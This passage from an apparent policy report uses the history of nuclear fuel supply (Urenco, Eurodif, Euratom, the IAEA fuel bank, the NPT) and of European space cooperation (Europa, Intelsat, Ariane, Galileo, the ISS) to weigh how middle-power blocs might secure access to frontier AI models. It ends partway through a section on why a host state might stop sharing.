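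The decisive American offer also came slightly before Britain's successful thermonuclear test on 8 November 1957. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October, and three weeks later President Eisenhower promised Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, that he would ask Congress to change the law. A *New York Times* report preserved by the New Zealand archive Papers Past credited the administration's decision to fight for the change to "the indirect assistance of the Soviet sputnik". Still, British scientists had been testing thermonuclear devices since May, with disappointing yields, and the Americans could see that they were close to success.

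A condition set by Congress, rather than Sputnik, explains why only Britain benefited. Eisenhower wanted more freedom to cooperate with all of America's NATO allies, but Congress allowed exchanges of weapons data only with a country that "has made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". The condition is still in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* title. Only Britain met it in 1958. At a meeting with Macmillan that June, the secretary of state called the committee's amendments satisfactory, "though not quite what we had wanted", according to the American record, Dale's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

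Britain's weapons research also gave it something to offer the Americans. At the first meetings in August 1958, the Americans disclosed nine weapon designs and the British seven. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American programme, told Congress that some of the British advances would be useful.

France tested a bomb in February 1960 and could plausibly have claimed "substantial progress", but it never got an agreement similar in scope to Britain's. Capability was a legal condition for exchanging weapons data, but it was not enough without political trust. Sputnik explains the timing of Britain's agreement better than capability or trust does. Having its own model developer might similarly qualify a bloc for an exchange with American laboratories, but the bloc could still wait years for an American government that wanted one.

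Even the repaired relationship left the final decision to the United States. Macmillan told the House of Commons in June 1957 that the existing civil agreement "permits, but does not oblige" the two countries to exchange detailed reactor designs (Hansard, 1957). The military agreement worked similarly. Eisenhower had to determine that the first exchange would promote American security without unreasonable risk (U.S. State Department, *Letter From Acting AEC Chairman to Eisenhower*).

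Britain soon came to rely on the arrangement, buying American submarine missiles and fitting them with British warheads. *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (2024) describes a secret 1987 memo in which British officials assessed how easily the United States could withdraw. They found the missile contract about as secure as Britain could expect, but concluded that the exchange of information depended heavily on whether the Americans still found Britain credible. Between 1963 and 1971, when Britain had stopped testing nuclear weapons, the United States withdrew help with everything except basic technology. In 2024 the two governments extended the agreement indefinitely. The article attributes the agreement's survival more to politics than to technical merit, which is consistent with the comparison with France.

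### Enriched uranium and the two European plants

Most power reactors need fuel in which the share of one isotope, uranium-235, has been raised from the natural 0.7 per cent to between 3 and 5 per cent. Enrichment plants do this. Few countries have them, because the same process carried further makes material for bombs. In the early 1970s American government plants supplied nearly all the enriched uranium for reactors outside the communist countries.

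In July 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission stopped signing new long-term enrichment contracts because it had already sold all the capacity it expected to have. Foreign utilities that had planned reactors around American fuel had to look elsewhere, even though the commission was rationing supply rather than trying to pressure them. Rationing is the second of the three dangers Leicht describes for AI imports.

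Europe had started on alternatives before the halt. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Treaty of Almelo, which created the enrichment company Urenco, in March 1970. All three had been developing gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the isotopes with a small fraction of the electricity the American plants used. They expected demand to grow and didn't want to depend on a single foreign supplier. A joint venture also let West Germany enrich uranium without alarming its neighbours. France's rival project, Eurodif, also dates from before the halt, in 1973, although by then Washington was already asking customers to commit years in advance. The halt made both projects easier to justify and their output easier to sell.

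Urenco's founders separated political control from the running of the business. The British, Dutch and German governments each have one representative on a joint committee, which must agree unanimously on matters such as technology transfer, safeguards and export conditions. The company runs the plants and sells enrichment commercially. The British state owns a third of it, the Dutch state another third, and two German utilities the rest. All three countries have plants, so a member that fell out with the others would still have centrifuges on its own soil. But it would find it harder to develop the next generation, because a separate company designs and builds them.

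The governments have since admitted outsiders on narrower terms. Under a 2005 treaty, France's nuclear company bought half of the centrifuge maker and could install its machines in France, but French operators did not get the knowledge to make them. The United States accepted a similar arrangement for a Urenco plant in New Mexico. By 2013 that was the only commercial enrichment plant operating in the United States, so the country partly depended on Urenco's founders, which it had once supplied.

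Joint control had drawbacks. Any of the three governments could block an export, and in the late 1970s Dutch members of parliament irritated the other two partners by demanding tougher conditions on a contract to supply Brazil. Sharing the technology also meant it could be stolen from more places. In the mid-1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer working for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan, which used them in its weapons programme.

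### Iran owned a share and received no fuel

In Eurodif, by contrast, France built one large plant at home with its own technology, and Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden bought shares that entitled them to part of the output. Sweden soon left, and in 1975 Iran, then under the Shah, took over Sweden's 10 per cent share through a joint holding company with France. Iran also lent about $1 billion towards construction.

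The plant opened in 1979, the year of the Iranian revolution. The new government didn't want the Shah's nuclear programme at first, so it stopped its payments and asked for the loan back. Later it claimed its share of the enriched uranium, but France refused to deliver it. The two governments fought over the money and the contract through the 1980s and settled in 1991. France repaid the loan with interest, and Iran remained an indirect shareholder without a right to uranium.

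France and Iran had both broken commitments, but Eurodif still shows the limits of a shareholding when the whole plant is in another country. A court or a negotiation could turn Iran's legal claim into money, but neither could make a French plant ship uranium to a government that France no longer trusted.

Iran then acquired its own enrichment technology, partly by buying designs and components from Khan's network. Its first centrifuges were based on the designs he had copied in the Netherlands. Iranian officials later cited Eurodif as a reason for refusing to rely on foreign fuel. The broken contract is at most part of the reason for Iran's enrichment programme, since Iran had other motives, including the option of a weapon. But the officials' argument was hard to answer, because anyone offering Iran a share in a foreign plant had to explain why that plant would deliver when Eurodif had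 not.

### Guarantees agreed in advance

The six founders of the European Economic Community wrote a general access rule into the Euratom Treaty of 1957. The treaty requires that all users in the member states have equal access to ores and nuclear fuel, and forbids any user to seek a privileged position. A Supply Agency began work in 1960. It has first option on material produced inside the Community and the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts. If the agency can't supply a user within a reasonable time, or can do so only at an excessive price, the user can apply to buy directly from outside the Community. In practice, utilities usually negotiate their own deals and send them to the agency to sign.

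A court could enforce these rules. In the 1960s France bypassed the agency, arguing that the supply rules had lapsed because the member states had not renewed them after seven years. The European Court of Justice ruled against France in 1971. In the 1990s the agency also used its signature on supply contracts to limit dependence on the former Soviet Union, restricting how much cheap uranium utilities could buy from there. A German utility challenged this in court and lost.

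Rules that guarantee equal access can only divide the existing supply. In 1974 the Euratom rules could not create enrichment capacity that nobody had built. The rules also did not help the eastern members whose Soviet-designed reactors used fuel from one Russian manufacturer. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, those countries needed a second manufacturer to produce fuel that fit their reactors. The Supply Agency could encourage this but could not make the fuel itself.

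The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, keeps a physical reserve as well. The investor Warren Buffett offered $50 million for it through an American charity if governments would add $100 million, which they did. The IAEA opened the bank in Kazakhstan in 2017 and filled it in 2019 with 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. That is enough to fill the core of one large reactor, or to refuel it for about three years. A country can buy from the bank if it meets these conditions:

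1. Exceptional circumstances have interrupted its supply, and it can't get fuel on the market, from another government or in any other way.
2. The IAEA has found no diversion of its declared nuclear material, and the agency's board is not considering a safeguards problem there.
3. It has an agreement in force that lets inspectors check all of its peaceful nuclear activities.

The IAEA's director general decides whether the country qualifies. The buyer pays the market price in advance, and the IAEA uses the money to replace what it sold. The supplier that cut the country off cannot veto the sale, which is the bank's main attraction. But a manufacturer must still turn the uranium into fuel for a particular reactor. The bank is also in a landlocked country, so the IAEA signed transit agreements with Russia and China to get the uranium out.

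No country drew on the bank in its first five years with fuel in stock. The bank could still be useful as insurance, since the market worked well enough in that period that few buyers needed a last resort. But its conditions would exclude the governments most likely to be refused fuel. Iran, with its long history of disputes with inspectors, would have failed the second condition for much of the past two decades. The bank suits a buyer in good standing that is caught in a commercial dispute or a political quarrel unrelated to nuclear weapons. A hospital in Lyon was in a similar position in June 2026, but neither it nor any other user of a suspended AI model had an equivalent reserve to draw on.

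### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its shrinking bargain

The broadest promise is in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons renounced them and accepted inspections. In exchange, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. The five recognised nuclear powers also promised to negotiate disarmament.

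India, which never joined the treaty, tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreeing to hold back enrichment and reprocessing technology, which can make bomb material. Many developing countries complained that the exporters were rewriting Article IV without consulting the buyers. The exporters replied that the right in Article IV applies only to activities consistent with renouncing weapons and doesn't oblige anyone to sell a particular machine. That is a respectable legal reading, but a country that had signed in 1968 expecting to build a full fuel industry could still feel that it had renounced weapons for good while the other side had narrowed its promise.

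Domestic law narrowed promises too. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel for India's Tarapur reactors for thirty years. In 1978 Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, whose stated purpose includes cooperation "to meet the energy needs of all nations" (U.S. Code, 2014). The act also required foreign buyers to accept inspections of all their nuclear activities, which India would not do. The United States made its final shipment under President Carter, and France took over as supplier in the early 1980s. Congress had also changed the terms of an existing promise in 1946, but it did not know about that promise at the time.

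Because of this, when India negotiated a new nuclear agreement with the United States in the 2000s, it asked for a fuel reserve that could keep its reactors running through another cut-off. Under the U.S. Code, any such reserve should be "commensurate with reasonable reactor operating requirements". A supplier that limits the customer's stockpile keeps some of its leverage. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group also exempted India from its usual rules, so India got access without ever signing the NPT, although some signatories had been told they had to sign to get it.

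### Chips in exchange for regulation

AI researchers have drawn on this history mostly for ideas about controlling dangerous systems. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) contains the most developed proposal for a bargain over access. It proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety and security standards for frontier AI and check whether countries follow them. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT, would bar its members from exporting large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country the agency had not found compliant. A country that came into compliance could start importing them.

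Belfield thinks chips are better suited to these controls than uranium equipment. Each of the sensitive goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. The controls could also be narrow, because the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1 per cent of all high-end chips, by his and his co-authors' estimate. He would start with a registry of individual chips, then add random audits and on-chip security features, and only later tie exports to the new agency's inspections.

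He also warns that excluded countries would have more reason to smuggle chips or develop their own, that China might see the agreement as hostile, and that large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might object to a division between countries allowed a dangerous capability and countries denied it. He answers the first two concerns by saying that American export controls already have these effects, and that his agreement at least offers a way out. He says the proposal depends on progress continuing to need ever more compute in large, visible data centres, and would be less useful if distributed training advanced, as it has since he wrote.

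The nuclear record suggests that Belfield's bargain has another weakness for middle powers. Like the civil agreement that Macmillan described to Parliament, it would permit exports to a compliant country but would not oblige anyone to sell. A country could pass every inspection and still find that an American company had no chips to spare, or that Congress had added a new condition. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have more influence over the terms than India or Iran had, because Belfield counts them among the few countries whose participation the bargain needs. Most members of a likely bloc, though, would be buyers without that influence.

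He also proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together, in a public-private partnership with strict security. If all the training took place at American sites, then much like Britain in 1943, the allies would contribute people and money to a joint project while the operating knowledge accumulated in American facilities.

In *Access is Not Safety*, which addresses nuclear disarmament scholars directly, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey prefer a partnership without the United States, arguing that it "would guarantee its members access to its own models". Eurodif is a reason for caution about that guarantee, because Iran's share in the plant did not secure it enriched uranium. Urenco is a more encouraging precedent, since each founder had centrifuges on its own territory. An AI model is far easier to distribute than an enrichment plant, and a bloc could put a complete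 working copy in every member state for little more than the cost of storage.

### Fuel keeps, but models go out of date

A reactor consumes its fuel, so a supplier has to keep delivering. But fresh uranium can be stored for decades without degrading, so if deliveries stop, a country with two years' supply can run its reactors at full power and use that time to negotiate before they have to shut down.

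Unlike uranium fuel, a stored AI model isn't used up by running it, but it falls further behind the frontier from the first day. Suppose a country's stored model is four months behind when access ends, about the lag Epoch AI measured for open-weight models in 2026. If the country gets nothing newer for a year and the frontier keeps moving, it will be sixteen months behind. That lag would matter far more to a cybersecurity agency than to a tax office. A reserve of model weights therefore has to add each new version, while the 90 tonnes of uranium in Kazakhstan can be stored until they are needed.

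Installed chips keep working if supplies are cut off, but Belfield points out that chips are hard to stockpile because newer generations quickly overtake them. Access to a closed model over the internet can't be stored at all. It is more like electricity from a neighbour's power station than fuel, and there is no equivalent of the fuel bank for it.

Copying also changes what the supplier risks. A country that sells a tonne of enriched uranium gives up only that tonne, but a developer that hands over its weights gives up the whole model, and anyone who gets a copy can make more. Weights are more like Khan's centrifuge designs, which spread from the Netherlands to Pakistan and then Iran. But a centrifuge design from the 1970s can still enrich uranium for a bomb, while a two-year-old model can no longer compete at the frontier. Suppliers will therefore want to delay handing over weights until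 they are worth less, while recipients will want them early.

If a bloc expelled a member, as France shut Iran out of Eurodif, it could withhold future models, shared compute and technical help, but the expelled government would keep every model it already had. Although IAEA inspectors can weigh uranium and check the seals on a container, nobody can reliably confirm that a former partner has deleted its last copy of a model.

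## What does space cooperation show about building a shared capability?

Withholding future models from an expelled member penalizes it only if the rest of the bloc can keep producing them. Space is the field where middle powers have the longest record of producing difficult technology together. Western European governments have built rockets and satellites together since the early 1960s, usually while the United States was offering them something similar for less money. Their first joint rocket never put a satellite into orbit. Their second, Ariane, launched satellites for customers around the world, but in 2024 the EU had to hire an American company to launch its navigation satellites.

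### Why the Europa rocket failed

The European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) set out in the early 1960s to build a satellite launcher called Europa. Britain contributed the first stage, Blue Streak, which it had designed as a nuclear missile and then cancelled. France built the second stage, Coralie, and West Germany the third, Astris. Each government placed the contracts with its own industry, and ELDO's secretariat had to make the stages fit together.

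The first two flights with a live second stage, in August and December 1967, both failed because that stage, Coralie, malfunctioned, according to *A History of the European Space Agency* (Krige and Russo, 2000). In July 1966 ministers had capped the programme at 626 million accounting units, each worth about one US dollar, but by May 1968 a working group put the likely total at between 710 and 770 million. Britain refused to pay anything above the cap, arguing that the rocket would cost far more than an American one and had no foreseeable worthwhile economic use. ELDO responded with an austerity plan in which most of the savings came from work its engineers had not yet finished.

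On 5 November 1971 an improved version, Europa II, took off from French Guiana and flew normally for 130 seconds. Then its guidance computer stopped, and the rocket leaned over and broke up 20 seconds later. An inquiry led by Robert Aubinière, the head of the French space agency CNES, found that the computer was a prototype from a fighter aircraft programme that had since switched to a different one. In the third stage, one company had made the upper part of the electrical system and another the lower part, and the wiring between them followed "none of the elementary rules" for keeping signals apart from power lines. Nobody, including the firm in charge of the stage, took responsibility for that wiring.

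Inventing Europe's *Europe goes up with a bang* summarizes the inquiry as finding that the fault lay in how the parts were joined, not in the parts themselves. That slightly understates the problems with the parts, given the computer and Coralie's record. But both companies involved in the wiring were German, so national rivalry can't explain why they failed to coordinate. Aubinière's commission blamed the secretariat's lack of technical authority, which stemmed from the founders' demand that national agencies place the contracts. ELDO had no central team that could overrule a contractor, and some of its contracts lacked even basic technical documents. The commission thought that a secretariat with real authority and another 21 to 27 million accounting units could make the rocket fly. The member governments hesitated, and in 1973 they abandoned Europa.

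### A minority share in an American system

While Europa was failing, the same governments already part-owned a working satellite system. Intelsat, founded in August 1964, ran communications satellites for its members. Its founding treaty, published by the UK Foreign Office as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave each member votes equal to its percentage share of the costs.

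| Original members | Votes |
|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 |
| United Kingdom | 8.4 |
| France and West Germany | 6.1 each |
| Twelve other European members | 9.9 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 |

The United States had a majority of the votes by itself. But important decisions, such as the choice of satellites, needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held, so it had to win over some of its partners. If all the Europeans voted together, their 30.5 votes could block a decision, because Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 between them. However, if the committee could not agree on the first global system's design, budget, contracts or launches within 60 days, the treaty lowered the required margin to 8.5, so the United States could override the Europeans with the votes of those three countries.

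New members would dilute everyone's share, but the treaty limited their combined original share to 17 per cent. Their joining therefore could not reduce the American share below 50.6 per cent (61 × 0.83).

Intelsat's junior members got a working telephone and television service years before they could have built one, and a return on their investment. They could also use inventions from Intelsat's contracts free of charge in Intelsat equipment, although the treaty excluded anything related to launchers. Comsat, an American company, managed the system and had to spread contracts among the members in proportion to their shares, but only when bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery. American firms usually made the best bids because they had the experience. By the early 1970s, Americans provided about half of Intelsat's capital, while American companies received about nine tenths of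 its spending.

The members renegotiated, and the permanent treaty, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations, 1981), took effect in February 1973. It tied each member's share to its use of the satellites, capped any one governor's vote at 40 per cent, and ended Comsat's management contract after six years. The United States could still usually block a decision that needed two thirds of the vote, but it could no longer impose one, and all but three of the governors, voting together, could outvote it. The junior partners had gained a real say in less than a decade, largely because Intelsat needed their telephone traffic and permission to operate in their countries.

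The new treaty also protected the shared system from competition. A member that wanted a separate international satellite first had to consult the others, to avoid "significant economic harm" to Intelsat. The members could respond only with a recommendation, but an unfavorable one was a problem for any member that needed an American rocket.

### Symphonie

France and West Germany were in that position. In June 1967 they had agreed to build their own communications satellite, Symphonie. According to AAAR (2014), France welcomed the chance to share the cost and to limit technical cooperation between West Germany and the United States. Belgium and Italy showed interest in joining, but the two partners wanted to keep the project bilateral. Europa II was supposed to launch Symphonie, but after the explosion they had to ask NASA, the American space agency.

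In September 1972, NASA confirmed that it would launch a purely experimental satellite unconditionally. If the owners wanted the option of commercial use, the satellite would need the support of either Washington or two thirds of Intelsat's members, under the American reading of Intelsat's rules. Early in 1973, the French and German negotiators went to Washington and found the Americans inflexible. Krige and Russo report that the German negotiator, Herman Strub, wrote "Es ist schwer!" ("That's tough!") in the margin of the American conditions. The two satellites went up from Florida in December 1974 and August 1975, for experimental and humanitarian use only, according to Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie*.

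Many Europeans remember this as the reason Ariane exists. Hubert Curien, who later headed both CNES and the European Space Agency (ESA), credited Symphonie with helping bring about the decision to build the launcher, according to Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications*. Krige and Russo give it a smaller role. In their account, some in the French government already believed, "or convinced themselves", that Europe could not rely on American rockets, and NASA's inept handling of the negotiations gave them a crucial argument.

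The dates support the historians' version. A committee of European officials had warned in December 1967 that the United States would probably restrict launches of communications satellites, and CNES engineers had designed a replacement for Europa by September 1972. Governments approved that replacement in July 1973, seventeen months before the first Symphonie flew, so only the negotiations could have influenced them. West Germany's reaction is stronger evidence. It owned half of the satellite and faced the same conditions, but concluded that the Americans would refuse too few launches to justify the price of a European rocket. The restriction mattered to France because it had a design ready and was willing to pay for it.

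### What changed with Ariane

The ministers settled the matter in July 1973, after the Belgian minister Charles Hanin kept them negotiating until dawn, as SpaceDaily's *Thirty five years of Ariane* describes. Under the package they approved, France got the launcher, Britain got a maritime communications satellite, and West Germany got Spacelab, a laboratory that would fly in the American space shuttle. Each paid most of the cost of the project it wanted and contributed less to the others. The package also created ESA, which replaced ELDO and its sister organisation for scientific satellites.

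France paid a little over 60 per cent of Ariane's development costs and promised to cover large overruns. In return, CNES ran the programme, and a French company, Aérospatiale, was in charge of assembling the rocket. Other countries built important parts, but a single organisation, CNES, could now overrule any contractor, as Aubinière's commission had wanted for Europa. The engineers chose a design that relied mostly on technology they had already mastered. Ariane first flew on 24 December 1979, close to schedule.

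The partners had also limited what they would pay for independence. Under a 1968 rule, European space projects gave priority to a European launcher unless it cost more than 125 per cent of the American equivalent. In December 1971 the partners added that the limit would lapse if the United States ever refused to launch a European satellite. Members of an AI bloc could likewise commit in advance to buying from a shared developer as long as its prices stayed within an agreed margin of outside suppliers' prices. That limit would lapse if an outside supplier cut them off.

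A rocket programme also needs regular customers, because factories that build only one or two rockets a year lose skilled people. The founder of the launch company Arianespace recalls in Via Satellite that European governments did not have enough satellites to keep Ariane's production going, so it had to sell launches worldwide. In 1977 Ariane won its first order from Intelsat, the American-led system that had constrained Symphonie. The order helped to establish Ariane by persuading doubters that it could find customers abroad. According to the French Assemblée nationale, Ariane became the only launcher to stay in continuous service for 30 years in markets open to competition.

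### Does sharing out the contracts help or hurt?

Ariane's partners received work in proportion to their payments, and ESA applies the same rule to its programmes in general. Its convention defines a country's return coefficient as

*r* = (the country's share of contracts by value) / (its share of contributions).

A country that pays 10 per cent of the budget and wins 8 per cent of the contracts has an *r* of 0.8. If a country's *r* falls too far below the ideal of 1, ESA steers work towards that country's companies.

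This raises costs because the best supplier for a part may be in a country that has already received its share, and every extra supplier adds a contract and a boundary between teams. In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi blamed the rule for fragmenting the industry and recommended phasing it out. European Sources Online's *The Europa syndrome* describes an Ariane launch that failed because of an engine nozzle. A Swedish company had built the nozzle for a German company, which was working for a French company that took its orders from Arianespace and its specifications from elsewhere.

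But the rule keeps governments paying. A minister can defend a contribution to ESA much more easily if it comes back as jobs at home, and Intelsat had shown where the money goes without such a rule. Suppose that it makes everything dearer by a fraction *c*, and that without it members who supply a fraction *q* of the budget *B* would leave. With the rule the budget buys work worth *B*/(1 + *c*). Without it the remaining members can buy (1 − *q*)*B*. The rule is worth having if

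1/(1 + *c*) > 1 − *q*.

At an added cost of 10 per cent (an invented figure), it would pay for itself if it kept members who together supplied more than about 9 per cent of the money.

Countries can share out the work on a project and still put one organisation in charge. After the nozzle failure, ESA's members kept most of the national work shares but moved responsibility for producing the rocket to a single company. Europa and Ariane both had parts from several countries, and the large difference between them was that someone was in charge of Ariane. National work shares would be harder for AI developers to accommodate. A government can ask to build a rocket's nozzle or fuel tank, but a training run has few parts that a ministry can assign to a region. Data collection, testing, data centres and the applications built on a model would be easier to divide.

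### How Europe lost its independent access to space

By July 2023 Europe had no working rocket that could launch its navigation satellites. For some years it had launched Russian Soyuz rockets from French Guiana instead of building its own medium-sized launcher, but Russia withdrew them after invading Ukraine in 2022. Dubois notes in *Vega And Ariane 6 Woes Drive European Space Launch Crisis* that the smaller European Vega C failed on its first commercial flight that December. The last Ariane 5 flew in July 2023. Its successor, Ariane 6, was meant to fly in 2020 but first flew in July 2024.

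The EU therefore bought two launches from SpaceX, which carried four Galileo navigation satellites into orbit from Florida in April and September 2024. Before the launches, the EU and Washington agreed on how to protect the satellites' secret equipment on American soil. This time nobody restricted how Europe could use the satellites, but the EU again had to ask the United States to launch them, even though it had built Galileo to be independent of that country.

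Europe had kept spending on rockets. ESA's ministers chose Ariane 6 in 2014, when, as ESA acknowledges, very cheap rivals were already appearing. Its governments later added $267 million to pay for delays, according to de Selding's *Why can’t Europe be like SpaceX, Blue Origin, Rocket Lab?* While Europe was developing Ariane 6, SpaceX learned to land and reuse its boosters and took much of the commercial market on which Arianespace depended. SpaceX also launches thousands of satellites for its own internet service, Starlink, and Europe has no comparable source of demand. ESA's members have since agreed to subsidise Ariane 6 by up to €340 million a year.

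European customers did not always stay with European rockets either. In June 2024, days before Ariane 6's first flight, Europe's weather satellite agency moved one of its satellites to a SpaceX rocket.

Europe recovered from a temporary gap in its launch capability when Ariane 6 took over Galileo launches in December 2025. Officials had written in 1967 that Europe would irretrievably lose its position if it gave up launchers, which was too gloomy about a temporary gap. Europe could recover because it still had the factories, the launch site and the engineers. A shared fast follower in AI would preserve the same option to recover.

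### Galileo: a second system beside a free one

Galileo duplicates the Global Positioning System (GPS), which the US military runs and lets anyone use for free. The European Commission began promoting the idea in 1999. European officials disliked relying on a foreign military for a signal that their ships, aircraft and banks used every day, though they did not expect Washington to switch it off. Until May 2000, the United States had also deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate than the military one.

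American officials said they saw no compelling need for Galileo. They also objected that Europe planned to put its encrypted government signal on frequencies that overlapped with a new American military signal. In a war, the United States could not have jammed Galileo without jamming its own forces' signal. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defence, warned his NATO counterparts about the consequences for the alliance's operations.

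In June 2004 Europe and the United States reached an agreement. Europe moved its encrypted signal, and both sides agreed on a common design for their civilian signals so that one cheap receiver could use both systems. Europe kept its satellites but accepted that the American military would be able to deny Galileo to an enemy in a particular area. Europe made concessions, but it would have had no part in a negotiation about signals without a system of its own.

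Galileo was late and expensive. Its planners expected it to start in 2008, but the first public services began in December 2016. They also expected private companies to pay two thirds of the deployment cost. The companies saw little profit in competing with a free service, and that plan collapsed in 2007. The EU took over the whole bill, which had reached roughly €10 billion by 2020.

The delay did little damage because GPS kept working, and ordinary receivers now use both systems together. When a fault on the ground interrupted Galileo's signals for six days in July 2019, most users noticed nothing because their receivers fell back on GPS. Galileo would give them the same protection if GPS failed. A second AI model would protect only those users whose software could switch to it as easily.

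### Britain pays for a signal and leaves

Britain had paid about 12 per cent of Galileo's costs through the EU budget, and a company in Surrey had built the navigation equipment for most of the early satellites. After voting in 2016 to leave the EU, Britain learned that it would lose its place in Galileo's encrypted service, which is meant for armed forces and emergency services.

The EU's rules, which Britain had helped to adopt in 2011, gave only member states an automatic right to use the service and kept companies from other countries out of its most sensitive parts. The Commission would negotiate access to the signal but would not let Britain help design the security system. Theresa May's government replied that it could not trust its armed forces to a signal whose workings it could not inspect. In late 2018 it gave up the negotiation and began planning a British system. Cost estimates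 ranged from £3 billion to £5 billion, and the government dropped the plan in 2020. Britain did not get back the money it had spent on the EU system, and its forces still rely on the American signal.

Neither side broke a promise. The EU had good reasons to share the keys to a military signal only with states bound by its courts and security rules, and Britain could still use the open signal like everyone else. But Britain's payments had gone into a common budget, and it left with no satellite, signal or share of the capacity. Exit terms, whether for a satellite system or a shared AI model, are much easier to negotiate before anyone has a reason to leave.

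### The space station's barter

The International Space Station's partners own the parts that they supply and receive fixed shares of its use in return. The United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and a group of ESA members signed the present agreement in 1998. Europe contributed the Columbus laboratory and keeps 51 per cent of its capacity. NASA gets 46.7 per cent and Canada 2.3 per cent, in exchange for the power, crew support and robotic arm that Columbus needs. Japan has the same arrangement for its laboratory, Kibo. Outside the Russian part of the station, the partners also divide electricity and crew time:

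- United States, 76.6 per cent
- Japan, 12.8 per cent
- Europe, 8.3 per cent
- Canada, 2.3 per cent

The International Space Station partners share the common running costs in the same proportions but avoid sending one another money. Europe built two connecting modules in exchange for the launch of its Columbus laboratory, and covered part of its running costs by sending five cargo ships. European ministers liked this because the money went to European companies, which learned how to build a spacecraft that people could live in.

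The shares are more secure than Intelsat votes because no majority can reduce them, but they give little control over the station. The agreement reserves a lead role for the United States, and in 1993 it redesigned the station and brought in Russia, so the partners had to renegotiate their 1988 agreement. Japan built a centrifuge module for NASA in exchange for Kibo's launch. Kibo was still launched, but NASA cancelled the module in 2005, when it was well advanced, and it never flew.

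Europe also could not detach Columbus and use it elsewhere, because the laboratory depends on the station for power, air and crew. By contrast, the station depends on Russia's part, which has long provided most of the propulsion that keeps it in orbit. The American part supplies much of the electricity. Each country has needed the other to keep the station going, and they kept running it together after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

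### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Europe could develop its space systems slowly because the technology stayed useful for a long time. Galileo's first services arrived in 2016, eight years late, but ships still needed to know their position. Ariane 5 flew, with improvements, for 27 years. Engineers who had mastered a rocket engine could sell it for decades, which gave governments time to recover their investment and settle disputes over how to divide the work.

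An AI model that arrived eight years late would be nearly worthless. At the growth rate Abecassis and colleagues project, a leading training run would cost about 1,100 times as much after eight years, although growth may well slow before then. Even in space, the frontier moved quickly enough to hurt Ariane 6, which arrived ten years after ministers approved it, when a competitor had already lowered the price of a launch.

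It would also be hard to find a lead state to play the role France played in rescuing Ariane. France could pay 60 per cent of the cost of a rocket, but the same share of Leicht's $500 billion AI programme would be $75 billion a year for four years, more than 2 per cent of French GDP. A bloc might still give one state or company the technical authority that CNES had, but the other members would have to pay most of the cost while giving that partner control.

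## What would a mutual access guarantee have to contain?

A partner with that much control over a shared developer could also stop sharing what the developer produced. A mutual access guarantee is a binding promise among members not to cut each other off from shared models, compute or inputs, with a remedy if a member breaks it.

No group of middle powers appears to have signed a mutual access guarantee. In autumn 2026, 20 countries and the EU called for measures to control frontier models, but Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes their statement as "just a call to action". In November, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that the signatories will set up working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply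 chains and security, but mentions no promise by any of them to keep supplying the others.

### Access from a supplier and access among members

A country can instead buy access from outside. Leicht recommends framework agreements that would cover what an American developer supplies to the state and the minimum terms of its contracts with local firms. He prefers agreements with companies to agreements with the US government, because a quarrel over tariffs or defence can easily derail a technology agreement between governments. The Tech Prosperity Deal between Britain and the United States, much of which he liked, has stalled.

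A country could offer a compute-for-access deal, in which it provides sites and power for data centres where an American developer runs its models. In return, the developer promises that any model on sale in the United States will also be on sale in the host country. If the US government cuts off the country's access, the developer loses revenue from expensive data centres, so it has a reason to lobby for an exemption.

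That protection depends on how well the lobbying works. In June 2026, Anthropic wanted its foreign customers back, but it still took nearly nineteen days to restore Fable 5. The country could improve the deal with a "step-in right", which would let it run another model on the same chips whenever the developer's model was unavailable. Leicht's milder suggestion is that data-centre contracts should leave a country some choice of model provider.

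Chatham House recommends that countries aligning themselves with a superpower seek bilateral agreements that specify mutual obligations, access guarantees, rules on data and the conditions for suspending the arrangement. Brookings proposes a "contribution-for-access" principle for a coalition of middle powers, under which countries and companies would get rights to shared infrastructure and intellectual property that correspond to the money, energy, data or purchasing commitments they provide.

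Leicht relies on the supplier's commercial interest to make the guarantee hold, Chatham House relies on agreed terms, and Brookings relies on each member's fear of losing the shared benefits. Chatham House's list usefully covers suspension, since a supplier that may stop for any reason has promised very little. It also prepares for a cut-off by setting money aside and arranging other suppliers in advance. Members of a bloc have a better option, because they can hold the shared assets themselves.

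### Why the host may stop sharing

The member that hosts the model or the chips gains most from withholding them when they are most valuable. Ordinarily, it would gain little by cutting off its partners and would lose their money and researchers. But if sole access to the shared model would give the host a large lead in cyber operations or AI research, that lead could be worth far more to it than the partnership.

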